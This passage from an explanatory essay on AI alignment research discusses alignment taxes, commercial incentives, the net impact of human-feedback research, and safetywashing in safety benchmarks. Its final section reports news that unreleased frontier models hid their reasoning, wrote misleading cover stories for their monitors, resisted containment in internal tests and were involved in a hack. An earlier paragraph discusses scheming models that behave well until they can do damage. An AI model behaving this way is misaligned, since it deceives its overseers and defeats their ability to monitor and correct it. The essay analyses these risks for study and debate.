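No AI company has tried this yet. Auditors need to be experts with long access to a company's internal work, and few such people are independent of the companies. A company racing its competitors would also be tempted to weaken the standard. But the audits would test whether people still understand the research when they approve it, as Leike's plan requires.

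These tests would not show whether the research is right. A physicist in 1880 could have passed by explaining the theory of the aether in detail and answering every question about the experiments, even though the theory was wrong.

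## Does this research make AI safer or only more capable?

Research that gets a model to use more of its ability makes the model more useful as well as better aligned. The effect can be large, as it was for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained on human examples and ratings. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Leike reports that people on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, with 175 billion.

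Supporters of this research expect companies to adopt its methods because they are profitable. Critics reply that if the methods are profitable, companies would do the research anyway, and that it may lead to dangerous systems sooner.

### Three alignment taxes

An alignment tax is any extra cost of aligning a system. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Yudkowsky, and Christiano popularised the term. Leike distinguishes three kinds.

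| Tax | What it costs the developer | Leike's example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Some of the model's skill | The first InstructGPT did worse than before on some tests of question answering and translation |
| Development | Money and researchers' time | InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3 |
| Time to deployment | Delay between pretraining and release | Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 |

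OpenAI removed most of InstructGPT's performance loss by mixing pretraining text into the later training. By the end of 2022, OpenAI could also do the alignment training in about three months because it could reuse data and code. The 5–20% figure is Leike's rough guess.

One can express a performance tax as the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. Leike thinks even 10% might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and more people went on to use those two. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

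An alignment tax can also be negative, as it was for most customers who switched from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. Companies don't need a regulator to make them adopt a method that improves their product. Solving under-elicitation would give them such an improvement, because they would get more from a model they have already paid to train. They have less commercial reason to protect against scheming, because monitoring a model for hidden objectives uses computing power and customers notice no benefit as long as the model behaves well.

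Leike expects performance taxes to matter less if AI systems do alignment research, since these systems would not be competing for customers. Suppose the research needed to align a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget. A tax of 1,000% would add ten times that amount and bring the total to 11%, which a company could still afford. Delay would remain a problem, because if alignment fell behind capability, developers would have to slow down or pause together, which Leike thinks would be very difficult to coordinate. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* draws a similar distinction and also identifies timing as the weak point of training advanced systems to have human values, because that is probably harder to get right than other proposals.

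### Would companies do the work anyway?

When Cotra proposed in 2021 that researchers practise on models that know more than their supervisors, an approach called sandwiching, she expected people to object that it looked like ordinary profit-seeking. She replied that a company seeking profit would often improve results by building a bigger model, whereas she wanted researchers to get more out of a model of fixed size. Such a company would also choose the easiest profitable tasks and use any trick that worked for the product at hand. Sandwiching makes a task harder than it needs to be by excluding the best supervisors, which makes no commercial sense unless a company expects to run out of qualified supervisors.

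A related objection is that the work isn't neglected, since many people want useful AI. Cotra accepted that companies would do some of it, but suspected that they were running very few projects like hers. Her example was research on summarising Reddit posts, published in 2020, which Christiano led because he was concerned about long-term risks. She thought that without him, it might have taken another year or so for anyone to produce human feedback work of that scale and quality.

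That reply was stronger in 2021. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since run many of the main experiments on criticism, debate and weak supervision, so outsiders can no longer assume that companies ignore the subject. But much of this work tested methods on problems with known answers, where ordinary training would have given better results right away. Companies have little commercial reason to run such tests today, which supports Cotra's claim that the research differs from product development.

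The objection Cotra took most seriously was that impressive demonstrations might attract investment in larger models. She replied that in 2021 spending on AI was about 100 times spending on the kind of alignment work she had in mind. If the two figures were $20 billion and $200 million, an extra $2 million would increase the alignment work by 1%. To speed up AI by the same proportion, it would have to attract $200 million of other investment, or $100 for every dollar spent. Cotra thought this unlikely but possible. She also wasn't convinced that faster AI progress would be bad overall, but she conceded that demonstrations attract more investment than written arguments do, which reduced her enthusiasm somewhat.

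Her calculation assumes that 1% more alignment work does as much good as speeding up AI by 1% does harm. Someone who expects the extra alignment work to achieve little should demand a much lower ratio than 100 to 1.

### Did human feedback research do net harm?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which made the worry about investment concrete. Two months later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work on human feedback he had done at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argued that debate and recursive reward modelling both need a way to learn from expensive human judgements, so somebody had to get the basic method working first. He also argued that researchers learn more about how human feedback fails by building systems that use it than by arguing about it.

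Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on human feedback and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He doubted that a delay would have been worth much anyway, because if AI systems had stayed hard to use, people would have underestimated them for longer and then increased spending more abruptly. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous.

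Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed sharply in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback training, which he considered its only substantial difference from GPT-3. If he was right, the research fails Cotra's test unless it cost at least $100 million.

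Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant, released when the public had not noticed how good language models were. He thought a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. The InstructGPT result doesn't settle this, because it compares human feedback with no such training rather than with imitation. OpenAI could launch ChatGPT to an unprepared public only once, so there is no second launch to compare it with.

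Christiano also said in the discussion of his post that others would have developed the method before long, or used cruder ones that worked just as well. But if others would soon have done the work, its benefits were smaller as well as its harms. Christiano's case is strongest for the research that human feedback made possible, such as debate, because companies had less reason to hurry it.

He thinks an improvement to human feedback counts as alignment research only if there is an argument that it helps with an important failure. One of the projects he favours is training models to answer correctly where people can't easily judge the results.

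### Improving the trade-off between capability and safety

Wentworth suggests distinguishing such projects by whether they improve the trade-off between safety and capability. An advance in alignment improves it by letting people use more capable systems at any given level of safety. A measure that only stops a system from doing anything unfamiliar trades usefulness for safety. Wentworth calls this framing a severe oversimplification, since real systems differ in many more than two ways.

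Suppose a company's model can do 80 of the 100 kinds of work its customers want, with a 4% risk of a serious accident each year. If the company forbids all unfamiliar work, the model does only 50 kinds and the risk falls to 1%. If the company instead finds a better oversight method, the model might do all 80 at a risk of 1%. The company could stop there, or it could use the same method to release a stronger model that does 95 kinds of work and brings the risk back to 4%. AI would then be more useful but no safer.

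Whether the method reduced the danger depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have released the stronger model anyway, at a risk of 10%, the method has prevented more than half of the expected accidents. If it would have kept the old model instead, the method has not improved safety. The critics' case therefore depends on developers being willing to wait, and the supporters' case is strongest if they are not.

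A method that only seems to work is worse than either. If the company believes the risk is 4% when it is 10%, it may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Christiano considered a version of this objection, that human feedback hides problems by removing their visible signs. He replied that researchers can still study the problems in models trained without it, and that developers would otherwise hide the same faults with cruder fixes. This is a fair defence of human feedback against the alternatives, but it doesn't help a company that believes a hidden fault has been fixed.

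### Safety scores that rise with capability

To know whether a method has improved the trade-off, developers need to measure safety separately from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined don't. They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

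| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long stories (QuALITY) | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 78% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 29% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, three kinds | −28% to −43% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −46% to −53% |
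| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

Ordinary capability benchmarks agree with one another by about 68% on average, so the benchmarks in the first four rows could be mistaken for capability benchmarks. A company could raise those scores by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

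They show how a measure can mix the two with the example of calibration, which means being as confident as one is accurate. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome. When a model always states the same confidence, the score splits into

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the left-hand term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better (lower) score because it is more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 96% with accuracy, while a measure based on the calibration term alone had a correlation of only 20%.

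QuALITY and GPQA are in the table because researchers use them to test scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that many oversight methods tend to be capability research. Their correlation across models shows that better models answer more questions correctly. The debate experiments used QuALITY to compare the same judge with and without a debate, so a difference between the two scores can't come from using a bigger model. Ren and colleagues expect researchers to abandon such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, and they prefer measures with the comparison built in. PGR is close to such a measure because it compares a student with its own ceiling.

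Later studies partly confirm their finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of the same kind, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The exceptions were tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and tests of whether it refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, which seems to reflect how companies choose to balance the two.

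The two studies disagree about bias, at least partly because of the choice of test. Ren and colleagues considered bias mostly separate from capability. In one widely used test, BBQ, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning than with other measures of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

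For AI agents, the answer depends on how safety is measured. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which models read records of agents' actions and judge whether they were unsafe. Models with more general knowledge were more accurate overall, but hardly better at recognising harmless records. On a different test, of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios, the more knowledgeable of 21 models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between how safely agents behaved and their user ratings on Chatbot Arena.

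Scores on tests of what a model knows or recognises thus mostly improve with capability, but scores on tests of what it does often don't. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction too, but warn against relying on it without measuring. If it holds, bigger models won't make alignment research unnecessary, because alignment concerns how a model uses its abilities. A small sample of models can mislead, though. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks in their first seven models, but it disappeared when they had 18.

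### Failures that customers cannot see

Leike's argument that companies will adopt methods with no alignment tax holds for faults that customers notice. If a model ignores instructions or writes code that crashes, customers complain or leave, so the company has a reason to fix the fault. When customers can't judge the work, they may miss its faults, just as the raters who train the model may.

Suppose the company whose model gives polished answers has a competitor whose model gives brilliant but unfamiliar ones. The competitor's answers are right more often but look right less often, so customers who judge by appearance will buy the worse model. The competitor can win them back by training its model to give polished answers too, so the market adds to the pressure that spoiled the training.

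Customers have one advantage over raters in that they live with the results. A factory that follows a model's bad technical advice may find out within a week and change supplier. The threat of losing customers corrects errors that show up quickly and that customers can trace to the model. It does much less about a security hole that an attacker finds three years later, and least about harm to people who never bought the product. If a scheming model behaved well until it had the chance to do serious damage, customers would have no bad results to react to beforehand.

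Buyers could ask for better evidence, such as results on problems whose answers the seller didn't know. But a company that spends money on safety that buyers can't see will still lose business to one that doesn't, if their products look equally good. Leike says companies in a highly competitive market can't afford large alignment taxes unless somebody enforces the same standards on all of them.

### Models that companies hold back

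By late 2026 a lack of alignment was apparently keeping companies from releasing some of their most capable models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of them thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

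OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The article cites anonymous sources and gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous the models are. If the account is accurate, the companies now have a very large commercial reason to do alignment research, since success would let them sell models they have already built. It would also mean that developers sometimes delay releasing models, as the critics' case requires, so better alignment would put more powerful models into use.

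The same incentive favours methods that make a model look safe. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A company that trained such a model until its reasoning looked harmless might conclude that the model was ready for release. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety.

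A company can still use a model that it withholds from customers. An unreleased version of Claude produced Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plan to have AI systems align their successors would also rely on internal models. Some people in the industry favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. That would limit misuse by customers, but the companies' own staff would still have to supervise the models.
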